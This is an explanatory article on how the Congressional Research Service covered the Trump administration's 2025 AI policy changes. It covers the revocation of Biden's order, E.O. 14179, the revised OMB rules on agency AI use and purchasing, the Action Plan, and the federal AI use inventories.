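# Congressional Research Service coverage of the Trump administration's 2025 changes to AI policy

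## What CRS is and what it published on the 2025 changes

In 2025 the second Trump administration rewrote federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office and signed his own three days later. By the end of July the White House had also issued new rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI, and had published a national AI Action Plan. None of this needed a vote in Congress, but it left Congress to decide what to write into law, what to fund and what to monitor. Members and their aides go to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a nonpartisan research staff inside the Library of Congress, for help with such decisions. CRS described the changes in several publications in 2025 and 2026 and set out what Congress might do about them.

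### A research staff with one client

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) works only for Congress, as the law requires. It has served committees and Members of both chambers, regardless of party, for more than a century, according to its *About Site & FAQs*. Besides publishing reports, CRS writes confidential memoranda, runs briefings and seminars, testifies before committees and answers individual questions. Its confidentiality rule means that staff do not discuss work for one Member with any other congressional office. Outsiders therefore cannot see any advice CRS gave individual Members privately about the 2025 changes and can judge only what it published.

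Duke Law's *Sources for CRS Reports* (2019) notes that the law requires CRS reports to be published online. In March 2025, after the new President's AI order and before the new agency rules, the Library of Congress made CRS publications searchable on Congress.gov, the official site for federal legislation, as Ferguson announced in *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov* (2025).

CRS's written formats differ mostly in length and speed. A CRS Report (R) runs from several pages to more than a hundred. An In Focus (IF) is a two-page brief. In *Innovations in Support and Products* (2023), which set out the guidance for each format, CRS manager Julia Taylor described the In Focus as an executive-level handout that can accompany a longer report. An Insight (IN) is a short analysis of a fast-moving or narrow issue, according to a Library of Congress description relayed in infoDOCKET's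 *More Types of Congressional Research Service (CRS) Reports Added* (2019). A Legal Sidebar (LSB) is a brief look at a legal development. CRS marks each publication "new", "updated" or "archived". It has stopped revising archived publications, so they may be out of date.

CRS analysts lay out policy alternatives and the likely effects of each. They do not recommend any, because they work for both parties and a recommendation would side with some clients against others. Their reports are therefore full of phrases like "Congress might consider" and "on the other hand". Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, wrote the main CRS account of the 2025 changes, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Her treatment of how a law should define AI is typical. She wrote that policymakers might consider whether a definition is broad enough to keep applying as the technology changes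 and narrow enough to make clear whom the law affects, but she did not propose one herself.

She was equally cautious in describing the administration. She wrote that it had signalled an intention toward "what it characterizes as pro-economic-growth AI policies", attributing the label to the administration. An option's presence in a CRS publication is not a sign that CRS favours it, and not every "appears" or "might" marks a real doubt about the facts.

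### Executive orders, OMB memoranda and statutes

The Trump administration made its 2025 changes to AI policy through executive orders, memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and a policy plan. How long any of these last depends on their relationship to statute.

A statute is a law that Congress passes with the President's signature or over the President's veto. An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them, though the power is widely accepted, as Richards explained in the CRS report *Executive Orders* (2021). An order has legal force only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. A court can refuse to give effect to an order that rests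 on neither. An OMB memorandum ranks below an executive order. It is a written instruction from OMB, the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out laws and presidential policy.

A President can revoke or amend any executive order, including a predecessor's, but cannot repeal a statute. Congress can codify an order by writing its contents into law, and it can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on a power Congress delegated. Canceling an order is hard to do against a sitting President, who can veto the bill.

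OMB can replace its own memoranda and will do so when the President tells it to, but revoking an executive order does not automatically rescind the memoranda issued under it. After Biden's order was revoked, the law firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* treated it as an open question whether OMB's existing AI guidance would be rescinded or only changed. President Trump's January 23 order settled the question by directing OMB to revise its two Biden-era AI memoranda within 60 days, according to Akin Gump's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

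OMB could not stop issuing AI guidance altogether, though, because Congress had legislated on AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum to agencies on AI. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2023, required agencies other than the Department of Defense to keep an inventory of their current and planned AI uses. A President cannot remove these duties by executive order. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in laws, executive orders and guidance as of July 2025.

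Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since 2017, but by Harris's count fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills, and none created broad powers to regulate AI. Presidents of both parties had relied on executive orders instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* notes that an order lets a President act without waiting for Congress to legislate or for an agency to finish a rulemaking. However, the next President can reverse the order just as quickly.

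### The sequence of events

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order (E.O.) 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump signs E.O. 14148, which revokes E.O. 14110 along with many other Biden orders.
- January 23, 2025: President Trump signs E.O. 14179, which orders a review of actions taken under E.O. 14110, new OMB guidance and an action plan.
- April 3, 2025: OMB issues memoranda M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it.
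- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.

The administration came close to its own deadlines. E.O. 14179 set a 60-day deadline for the two OMB memoranda, which fell on March 24, counting from the signing. OMB issued both on April 3, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*. The order also allowed 180 days for the action plan, a period that ended on July 22 by the same count. The White House unveiled the plan on July 23, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Harris, writing for CRS, gave the due date as July 30, which fits a count from January 31, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal.

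### CRS on the Biden order

CRS published an overview of E.O. 14110 on November 17, 2023, eighteen days after President Biden signed the order. The overview, by Harris and Chris Jaikaran, is *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Report R47843). A later version is dated April 3, 2024. CRS also published three Insights on the order's consequences for privacy policy, law enforcement and the military.

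Alexandra Neenan and Kelley Sayler wrote the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (Insight IN12286, December 12, 2023). They misdated the order to October 20 instead of October 30, but they correctly reminded Congress that a later President could revoke it because it was not in statute. They also wrote that Congress might consider codifying or revoking parts of the order. President Trump revoked it thirteen months after the Insight was published.

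These publications are the baseline for CRS's coverage of the 2025 changes. When CRS treats a presidential action on AI as its own subject, it publishes one general report and a handful of short notes, each discussing the order in relation to a different policy area.

### CRS on the changes of 2025

Within weeks of the revocation, on February 12, 2025, Harris and Rachael Roan, a CRS research librarian, revised the list of CRS's AI publications (the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an Insight). They kept the four publications on E.O. 14110 under a separate heading but noted in the heading that the order had been rescinded. They also warned that the original versions predated E.O. 14179 and did not necessarily address it.

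CRS published its main account of the 2025 changes, Harris's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Report R48555), on June 4, 2025. The report surveys how governments regulate AI, and the 2025 changes take up a modest share of it. It covers existing federal law, state law, executive action and the activities of Congress, then compares the United States with the United Kingdom, the European Union and China, and closes with options for Congress. The part on the executive branch describes the revocation, E.O. 14179 and the reporting of agencies' AI uses. The report covers the April OMB memoranda in a few sentences.

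The report's main limitation is its timing. Harris published it seven weeks before the Action Plan, so she could describe only the preparations: a comment period that closed on March 15, 2025, and reportedly drew more than 8,700 comments, and a remark by Vice President Vance in Paris about avoiding "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The Congressional Research Service's official copy is dated June 4, and no later version has been found. Even an update would have left out part of the plan, because Harris excluded computing chips, data centers and export controls from the report's scope, and infrastructure is one of the plan's three pillars.

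Of these publications, a brief on health care covers the plan most fully. The Congressional Research Service published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (In Focus IF13135), by health policy analyst Nora Wells, on December 17, 2025, almost five months after the plan. Its two pages cover how the January orders, the plan, several later orders and the health department's work bear on medicine. Wells notes that the plan seldom mentions health care settings, so her brief is a sound guide to only a small part of the plan.

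The third publication is *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (In Focus IF13268), by Jaikaran and colleagues, which the Congressional Research Service published on July 9, 2026. It explains E.O. 14409, the order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It also compares some of the order's tasks with those in E.O. 14110 and places the order in the longer history of federal AI policy.

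### How the coverage is spread

In April 2026, Harris and Roan published the list of CRS's AI publications as a report, *Artificial Intelligence* (R48909), which CRS updated under the same title on November 20, 2026. Counting the publications listed in the two versions shows where CRS focused its work. The figures below count a video and its podcast version as one item.

| Category | April 14, 2026 | November 20, 2026 |
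|---|---|---|
| Overview: technology and regulation | 6 | 13 |
| Generative AI | 7 | 7 |
| Biological sciences | 3 | 5 |
| Defense (later also national security) | 7 | 12 |
| Economics and labor | 3 | 7 |
| Elections | 2 | 2 |
| Facial recognition and biometrics | 3 | 4 |
| Finance | 4 | 5 |
| Health care | 4 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 10 |
| Patents (later also other intellectual property) | 2 | 3 |
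| Right of publicity | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 75 |

The list grew by more than half in seven months, with the largest gains in infrastructure and the general overview. Neither version includes a publication devoted to E.O. 14179, the Action Plan or the OMB memoranda. The only publication in the November version whose title names an executive order is the brief on E.O. 14409. Judging by their titles, the closest to a general treatment of the 2025 changes, apart from Harris's report, is a video by Harris and Katherine Segarra called *Federal AI Legislative and Policy Update*. The four publications on E.O. 14110 and their heading were gone from the list by April.

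The list is selective and leaves out publications that mention AI only in passing, so CRS may have written about a subject even if the list has nothing on it. Searches beyond the list have also found no Insight on any of the three subjects.

The documents themselves may explain part of this. Biden's order set more than 100 specific tasks for over 50 agencies, which gave analysts in many fields something to explain. E.O. 14179 mostly directed officials to review, revise and plan, which left analysts less to explain. This reasoning doesn't fit the Action Plan well, because all three of its pillars contain policy goals and recommendations. It probably also matters that CRS divides its work by policy area. A health policy analyst will cover the health parts of a White House plan, but there may be no single analyst responsible for the whole of a plan that spans every field.

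## What the revocation ended and what replaced it

President Biden's E.O. 14110 mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies. Congressional Research Service report R47843, by Harris and Jaikaran, sorted the more than 100 tasks into eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, AI bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, federal use of AI, and international leadership. It listed each task that had a deadline, with its lead agency and due date. The safety and security tasks, for example, required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for developing safe AI and the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

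Few of the tasks put demands directly on companies. The main exception was section 4.2, where Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, certain powerful AI models. They had to describe how they trained and tested the models and who owned the data. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. At first, a company had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). CRS cited researchers who estimated in 2023 that no model had reached that figure and that OpenAI's GPT-4 was just below it.

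By the time President Trump revoked the order, most of its safety deadlines had passed. Harris and Jaikaran listed 27 requirements under safety and security. Of these, 23 had first deadlines before January 20, 2025, and two had no date. The other two were security reviews of federal data, due on January 22, 2025, and guidance on labeling the government's own digital content, due that June. A passed deadline doesn't prove that an agency finished the work. But the revocation could not undo studies that agencies had already delivered, so it mattered most for continuing duties.

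### Which order revoked it

President Trump revoked Biden's E.O. 14110 in section 2(ggg) of E.O. 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), three days before he issued E.O. 14179, which many accounts name as the revoking order. Section 2 lists 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, and Trump gave the same total of 78 in a later order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. E.O. 14110 appears in the list between orders on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason specific to AI.

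The wording of E.O. 14179 probably explains the confusion. Its first section includes the words "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later section revokes anything, and Section 5 refers to E.O. 14110 as already "revoked". The notes to Title 15, Chapter 119 of the U.S. Code attribute the revocation to E.O. 14148, as did President Trump in a March 17, 2025, letter to the Speaker of the House. He wrote because E.O. 14110 had amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. He told the Speaker that the emergency remained in effect.

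CRS correctly identified E.O. 14148 as the revoking order. Harris named it in R48555, and Wells cited the exact subsection in her health care brief.

### E.O. 14179 and the review of earlier actions

In the two-page E.O. 14179, President Trump made it national policy to keep and extend American "dominance" in AI, for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. Biden had described AI as holding both promise and peril, and had said that gaining its benefits required reducing its risks. Trump's order does not use the word "risk", and the only fault in AI systems it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

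Section 5 set up a review of everything agencies had done under the Biden order. The President's science and technology assistant, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser ran the review and had to identify any action that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. The agency responsible then had to suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose doing so. Until that was done, officials had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

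The review overlapped with an existing one under section 3(b) of E.O. 14148, in which the President's domestic and economic policy directors were reviewing actions taken under all 78 revoked documents. Both reviews had legal limits. The agencies could act only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", so an agency would usually need a new rulemaking to withdraw a formal regulation.

President Trump told the three officials to start the review immediately but set no deadline and did not require them to publish their findings, so the review's effect is hard to trace from outside. In June 2025 Harris wrote for the Congressional Research Service that the extent to which the earlier activities might support current aims was "to be determined". Six months later Wells quoted the order's instructions for the review but reported no results.

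E.O. 14179 also gave the same three officials 180 days to submit an action plan to the President. The plan was due on July 22, not July 30 as Harris states, because the order set the deadline "within 180 days of this order" and bears the date of its signing. CRS had counted from the signing date before. In R47843, Harris and Jaikaran dated the 90-day tasks in E.O. 14110 to January 28, 2024, 90 days after Biden signed it. The deadline for the action plan applied to its submission, so its publication on July 23 doesn't show that the officials were late.

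### What happened to work already under way

Revoking an executive order removes the President's instruction. What happens to actions taken under it depends on whether they have any other basis, as four cases show.

No statute required companies to report powerful models. Biden had created that duty with a power Congress had delegated, and it ended immediately with the revocation. Harris wrote that the requirements on both models and computing clusters were "no longer in force". She also reported that by May 2025 one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. By public estimates, then, a model crossed the threshold at about the time the rule ended. But the rule had also covered companies that only intended to build such a model, so some may have owed reports earlier.

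The threshold would have needed revision even if the order had survived. Harris noted that many models had already passed 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. The research group Epoch AI concluded that any regulators using a training compute threshold would have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

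The administration has since turned to voluntary arrangements with AI companies. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order of June 2, 2026 (E.O. 14409) as creating a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. In August the White House finalized a framework for testing these models but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026). On September 29 the White House announced another order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the Vice President used the announcement to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

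The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its strategic plan for AI on January 10, 2025, ten days before the revocation, as Biden's order required. The revocation removed that requirement but did not by itself withdraw the plan, which became subject to the two reviews. Wells's brief for the Congressional Research Service records no formal withdrawal, though it links to an archived copy of the plan rather than one on the department's own site. HHS published a new strategy on December 4, 2025, after more than ten months in which its plan had no presidential order behind it.

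The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) survived the revocation intact. The National Science Foundation launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024 to give researchers, students, small businesses and startups more access to the resources needed for AI research. E.O. 14110 had directed work on it, but the pilot also drew on the January 2023 report of a task force that Congress had created by statute. Harris still described it as a current program in June 2025, when a bill to make it permanent was before the House. The Action Plan recommended turning the pilot into a lasting operation. The program had lost one source of authority, but it still had a supporter in Congress and a purpose that suited the new policy.

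President Biden's other major AI order stayed in force six months longer than E.O. 14110. He signed E.O. 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It opened federal land to companies building the largest AI data centers. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy each had until February 28 to find at least three suitable sites, if possible, and until March 31 to invite proposals from companies. The companies would pay for the infrastructure, meet high labor standards and match their electricity use with new clean power. Biden wanted the sites fully permitted by the end of 2025 and the data centers built by the end of 2027.

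President Trump did not include this order among the orders he revoked on January 20, 2025, or in his second round of rescissions that March. The January list includes an order that Biden signed on January 16, two days after this one, so this order's late date can't explain its omission. The order's first deadlines therefore all fell while it was still in force under the Trump administration. Trump revoked it on July 23, in section 4 of E.O. 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025).

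President Trump's infrastructure order, like the Biden order it revoked, offers federal land for AI data centers. The two differ mainly in the conditions attached. Trump dropped the clean power requirement and directed support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, to projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load, involve at least $500 million in investment, protect national security or have a cabinet secretary's designation. He also told agencies to exempt more projects from detailed environmental review. If federal aid makes up less than half of a project's cost, agencies must presume that the aid alone does not trigger a review. His order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal as energy sources for data centers, while Biden's list of clean energy had included solar and wind.

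In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House justified the revocation by saying that Biden's order would have burdened data centers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The climate part is accurate, since the order addresses clean power throughout. Diversity requirements are harder to find in it, as its five guiding principles cover national security, competitiveness, clean power, consumers' energy costs, and benefits for workers and communities, and none mentions diversity programs.

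CRS's general accounts contain little about this episode. Harris left data centers out of R48555, and Wells described E.O. 14318 as an attempt to reduce federal barriers to building them, without mentioning that it revoked a Biden order. A congressional aide who read only those two publications could easily conclude that the January revocation had ended Biden's AI policy all at once.

### The Action Plan and the three orders signed with it

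Public preparation of the plan began on February 6, 2025, when the National Science Foundation published a request for comments in which it asserted that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI". Wells quoted that sentence without assessing it. The claim is strong, given that the order assigned most of its work to agencies and that no known model had reached its reporting threshold when Biden signed it. Harris took her figure of more than 8,700 comments from the notice on Regulations.gov, the government's website for public comments, while the White House has put the total at over 10,000. The difference may come from how the comments were counted, and interest was wide by either count.

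The result, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, recommends more than 90 federal actions under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its introduction calls for the United States to innovate faster than its competitors and to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The plan is a policy document, so its recommendations set out the administration's ambitions without changing the law. Companies have no duty to follow it, and an agency that wants to carry out a recommendation needs authority and money from a statute, an executive order or its budget.

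President Trump put parts of the program into effect immediately by signing three executive orders on the day the plan came out. E.O. 14318 covers data centers, which fall under the infrastructure pillar. E.O. 14320 creates a program to promote exports of American AI technology, which serves the international pillar. Under E.O. 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", agencies should generally not acquire large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas". The models they buy must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, where that is consistent with law. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive of the ideologies it targets.

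E.O. 14319 fits awkwardly with the rest of the program because it adds a condition on what AI companies' products may contain, after the administration had promised to remove burdens on those companies. The condition applies only to sales to the federal government, so a company can avoid it by giving up those sales. Federal purchasing rules, which OMB had already rewritten in M-25-22, govern how agencies apply it.

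### Health care as a worked example

In her brief, IF13135, Wells described what these documents meant for health care. She characterized the Biden administration's approach to AI in health care as generally focused on reducing risk, and wrote that under President Trump the focus had "generally shifted more toward rapid development and implementation". Her evidence includes presidential orders and individual programs.

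She started with section 8(b) of E.O. 14110, which gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services several tasks and led to the department's plan of January 10. (She described Biden as issuing the order "toward the close" of his administration, which is imprecise, since he had almost fifteen months left in office.) E.O. 14179 did not mention health, but it affected the sector through its general policy and through the review, which covered whatever HHS had done under the old order.

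Wells points to a passage in the Action Plan that shows the new approach. It lists health care among the critical sectors that are especially slow to adopt AI, and attributes the delay to distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and for reducing risk. It proposes a "try-first" culture as the remedy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, would help set up regulatory sandboxes or centers where researchers and companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools, provided they shared their data and results. The plan therefore treats the lack of risk standards as an obstacle to adoption, whereas Biden had treated the risks themselves as the problem.

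Two later orders added specific projects. On September 30, 2025, President Trump directed agencies to use AI in research on childhood cancer (E.O. 14355). On November 24, he launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI (E.O. 14363). His science adviser said the mission would bring breakthroughs in medicine and other fields.

Wells described two HHS programs that use AI directly. On June 2, 2025, the FDA announced Elsa, a generative AI tool that helps its employees with tasks such as reviewing clinical trial protocols. On June 27, the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, announced a pilot called WISeR. It tests AI and similar technology in prior authorization, the process of deciding in advance whether insurance will cover a treatment. The pilot applies to selected services in six states.

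HHS announced both programs weeks before the White House published the Action Plan, so the plan cannot have caused them. Wells did not say that it had, but a reader could infer from the order of her account that HHS was carrying out the President's policy. Her evidence fits better with HHS already moving in the same direction. She noted that Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who took office in February 2025, had repeatedly expressed interest in using AI more, both in health care and inside HHS.

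The strategy of December 4, 2025 finished replacing the January plan. HHS organized it around five pillars and a "OneHHS" approach, under which its divisions should share information and work together on AI. The aims include department-wide infrastructure and faster innovation. Reducing risk is no longer the main theme, but the strategy still covers AI security and compliance with privacy law.

The federal government had not produced a comprehensive set of standards for AI in health care under either President. Wells pointed out that states and private bodies were filling some of the gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, had issued guidance with an industry coalition, and another accreditor had started a program for health care AI. She suggested that Congress might start by considering who should take part in discussions about innovation and safeguards.

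## The revised rules for federal agencies' use of AI

The Biden administration's rules for agencies' own use of AI outlasted Biden's executive order by about ten weeks. In March 2024, OMB issued M-24-10 on using AI, and that September it issued M-24-18 on buying AI. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 instead of dropping them, because the two statutes on federal AI use still applied.

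### What the two statutes require

Harris described both laws in R48555 for the Congressional Research Service. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to tell agencies how to develop AI policies, remove barriers to using AI, and identify and reduce discriminatory effects, bias and unintended consequences. The act also created a center at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help agencies adopt AI.

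Besides requiring the inventories, the Advancing American AI Act added to what OMB must consider when it writes this guidance. It also required OMB to develop a way to ensure that contracts for AI address privacy, civil rights and liberties, and the protection of government data.

These duties limited what the new administration could remove. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed both new memoranda. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), Vought (2025) acknowledged that the 2020 act had "required the issuance of this memorandum". He also cited the act when he told agencies to mitigate unlawful discrimination. But he dropped the earlier instructions on equity and underserved communities, which went further than the act as Harris describes it.

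### The rules on using AI

M-25-21 required every agency to name or retain a chief AI officer within 60 days. This official promotes AI within the agency, maintains the inventory and oversees the riskier uses. The largest agencies also had 90 days to convene a governance board and 180 days to publish a strategy. The strategy must list the agency's most important AI uses and explain how the agency will improve its data, infrastructure and workforce. All agencies had 270 days to write a policy on generative AI.

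The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, access to services, health or critical infrastructure. Vought listed 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by law enforcement and decisions about benefits.

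Agencies must test a high-impact system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it in use, and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight, a route to human review or appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. They had until April 3, 2026, to document these safeguards, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The Biden rules had almost the same waiver.

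The exemption for pilot programs is a bigger change. An agency can try out a high-impact system on real cases without the full safeguards if the pilot is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out where possible. M-24-10, which OMB titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exempted only evaluating a product before buying it and testing under controlled conditions.

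### A benefits tool under the old and new rules

An agency might use an AI tool to score applications for a disability benefit before a caseworker decides each one. Both memoranda list benefits decisions among the uses that agencies must presume need safeguards, but the safeguards differ.

| Issue | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the presumption | Tool controls or significantly influences the decision | Tool serves as a principal basis for the decision |
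| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment with independent review | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk |
| Check for different performance across demographic groups | Required | No specific requirement |
| Public involvement | Agency must consult affected communities | Agency must offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to a person denied benefits because of AI | Required | No requirement |
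| Human review of a denial | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Option to have a human instead of AI | Required where practicable | No requirement |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Under the new rules, a rejected applicant can still seek human review. But unless another law requires it, the agency no longer has to tell her that AI contributed to the denial, and she can hardly challenge the tool if she doesn't know it was used. The agency must still monitor the tool for violations of civil rights law and describe any data it uses about legally protected groups, but it is no longer specifically required to check whether the tool is less accurate for some groups than for others.

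The agency might also argue that the score is only one of several things the caseworker considers, so the tool isn't a principal basis for the caseworker's decision. Under the Biden rules, only the chief AI officer could accept that argument, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The text of M-25-21 requires the officer to give OMB these decisions on request, although its table of deadlines calls for agencies to report them directly. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

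### The rules on buying AI

The purchasing rules changed less. President Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young (2024), had already required agencies to guard against vendor lock-in, which occurs when switching suppliers becomes too difficult or expensive. The requirement appeared in memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) kept that aim and specified how contracts could serve it. A contract might require a supplier to share its knowledge with the agency, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code produced under the contract, or be open about prices and licensing. Agencies must also be able to test a system regularly, using data the supplier hasn't seen.

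Vought also told agencies to "maximize" their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, consistent with law. He set no quota and no test for which products qualify. A model trained in one country by a company based in another could therefore be hard to classify.

Another provision bars suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. The Biden-era memo M-24-10 had already encouraged agencies to consider such a clause, and the new rules turned that encouragement into a firmer instruction. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) instead presented the provision as a departure from the Biden rules.

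The change of memoranda left a gap in the purchasing rules. Young's general rules applied to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, but Vought rescinded them eleven days later. Vought's rules apply to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to contract renewals after that date. Most AI purchases that agencies solicited in the six months between were therefore covered by neither set of rules, though other procurement law still applied.

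### A break or a continuation?

The White House (2025) said the memoranda would "fundamentally shift" the direction of policy. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". By contrast, Brookings, a Washington research organization, found the continuity more striking than the change a month later.

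Brookings has the better case on how agencies manage AI. Chief AI officers and their council, governance boards, inventories, impact assessments and waivers all predate the new memoranda. M-24-10 even required a strategy for removing barriers to AI, although that requirement sounds typical of the Trump administration. Vought mainly cut the time for writing the strategy from 365 days to 180.

However, Brookings dated the memoranda April 15 instead of April 3, so the compliance deadline it gave was 12 days late. It also wrongly described the public disclosure of waivers as new, although M-24-10 had required it.

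The White House's claim better fits the memoranda's protections for people affected by AI. Vought removed agencies' duties to notify these people and consult their communities, as well as the option to choose a human instead. Brookings also noted that his list of high-impact uses left out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. The Federation of American Scientists took a middle position, describing M-25-21 as similar to the Biden guidance in some elements but more flexible and more dependent on agencies' own choices.

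In R48555, Harris emphasized what the administrations had in common, writing that OMB's memoranda under both Presidents had told agencies to advance AI governance and innovation while managing risks. That is accurate, but too general to help a Member of Congress whose constituent has lost benefits. The report does not compare the two sets of safeguards, so its readers would not learn that agencies no longer had to notify such a person.

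### What the inventories show

Agencies' AI use was growing before the new memoranda. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 selected agencies reported 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and that their generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Harris reported more than 1,990 current and planned AI uses across the government as of January 23, 2025.

OMB published the next inventory on April 14, 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It listed 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105 percent increase from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported a 69 percent increase.

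The lower figure is more credible. The starting point of 1,757 is below even Harris's count, which left out retired uses, so it probably comes from an incomplete version of the 2024 inventory. Changes in reporting also account for some of the growth. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development, the agency told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The rest of the government still added about 1,000 uses.

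The inventories have long had gaps. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in December 2023 on meeting federal AI requirements, and Harris found 31 still listed as open in May 2025. That backlog built up mostly under President Biden. In September 2025, GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements, which may be one reason agencies struggle to keep up. Harris also cited a federal advisory committee's advice to narrow the reporting exceptions for sensitive law enforcement uses and common commercial products. In the 2025 inventories, some agencies listed their commercial AI products separately for the first time, according to FedScoop.

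### Compliance in 2026

Agencies labeled 445 AI uses as high-impact in the 2025 inventory, or 12.3 percent of the total. The year before, they had labeled 351 uses, or 16.5 percent, as affecting rights or safety. Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged under the Biden rules, they labeled 175 as high-impact in 2025 and did not label 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses that had not been flagged before gained the high-impact label. This supports the case for continuity, though Brookings could not trace every system.

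In more than half of the 32 downgrades, agencies said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also placed 110 uses in a new category for AI that they presumed to be high-impact but then decided was not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI plays any part in the decision.

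However, M-24-10 had already used "a principal basis" in its definitions and applied the broader "significantly influence" test only in its lists of presumed uses. Vought removed the broader test. He also added to the confusion by paraphrasing the definition in M-25-22 as "the primary basis", which would cover fewer systems.

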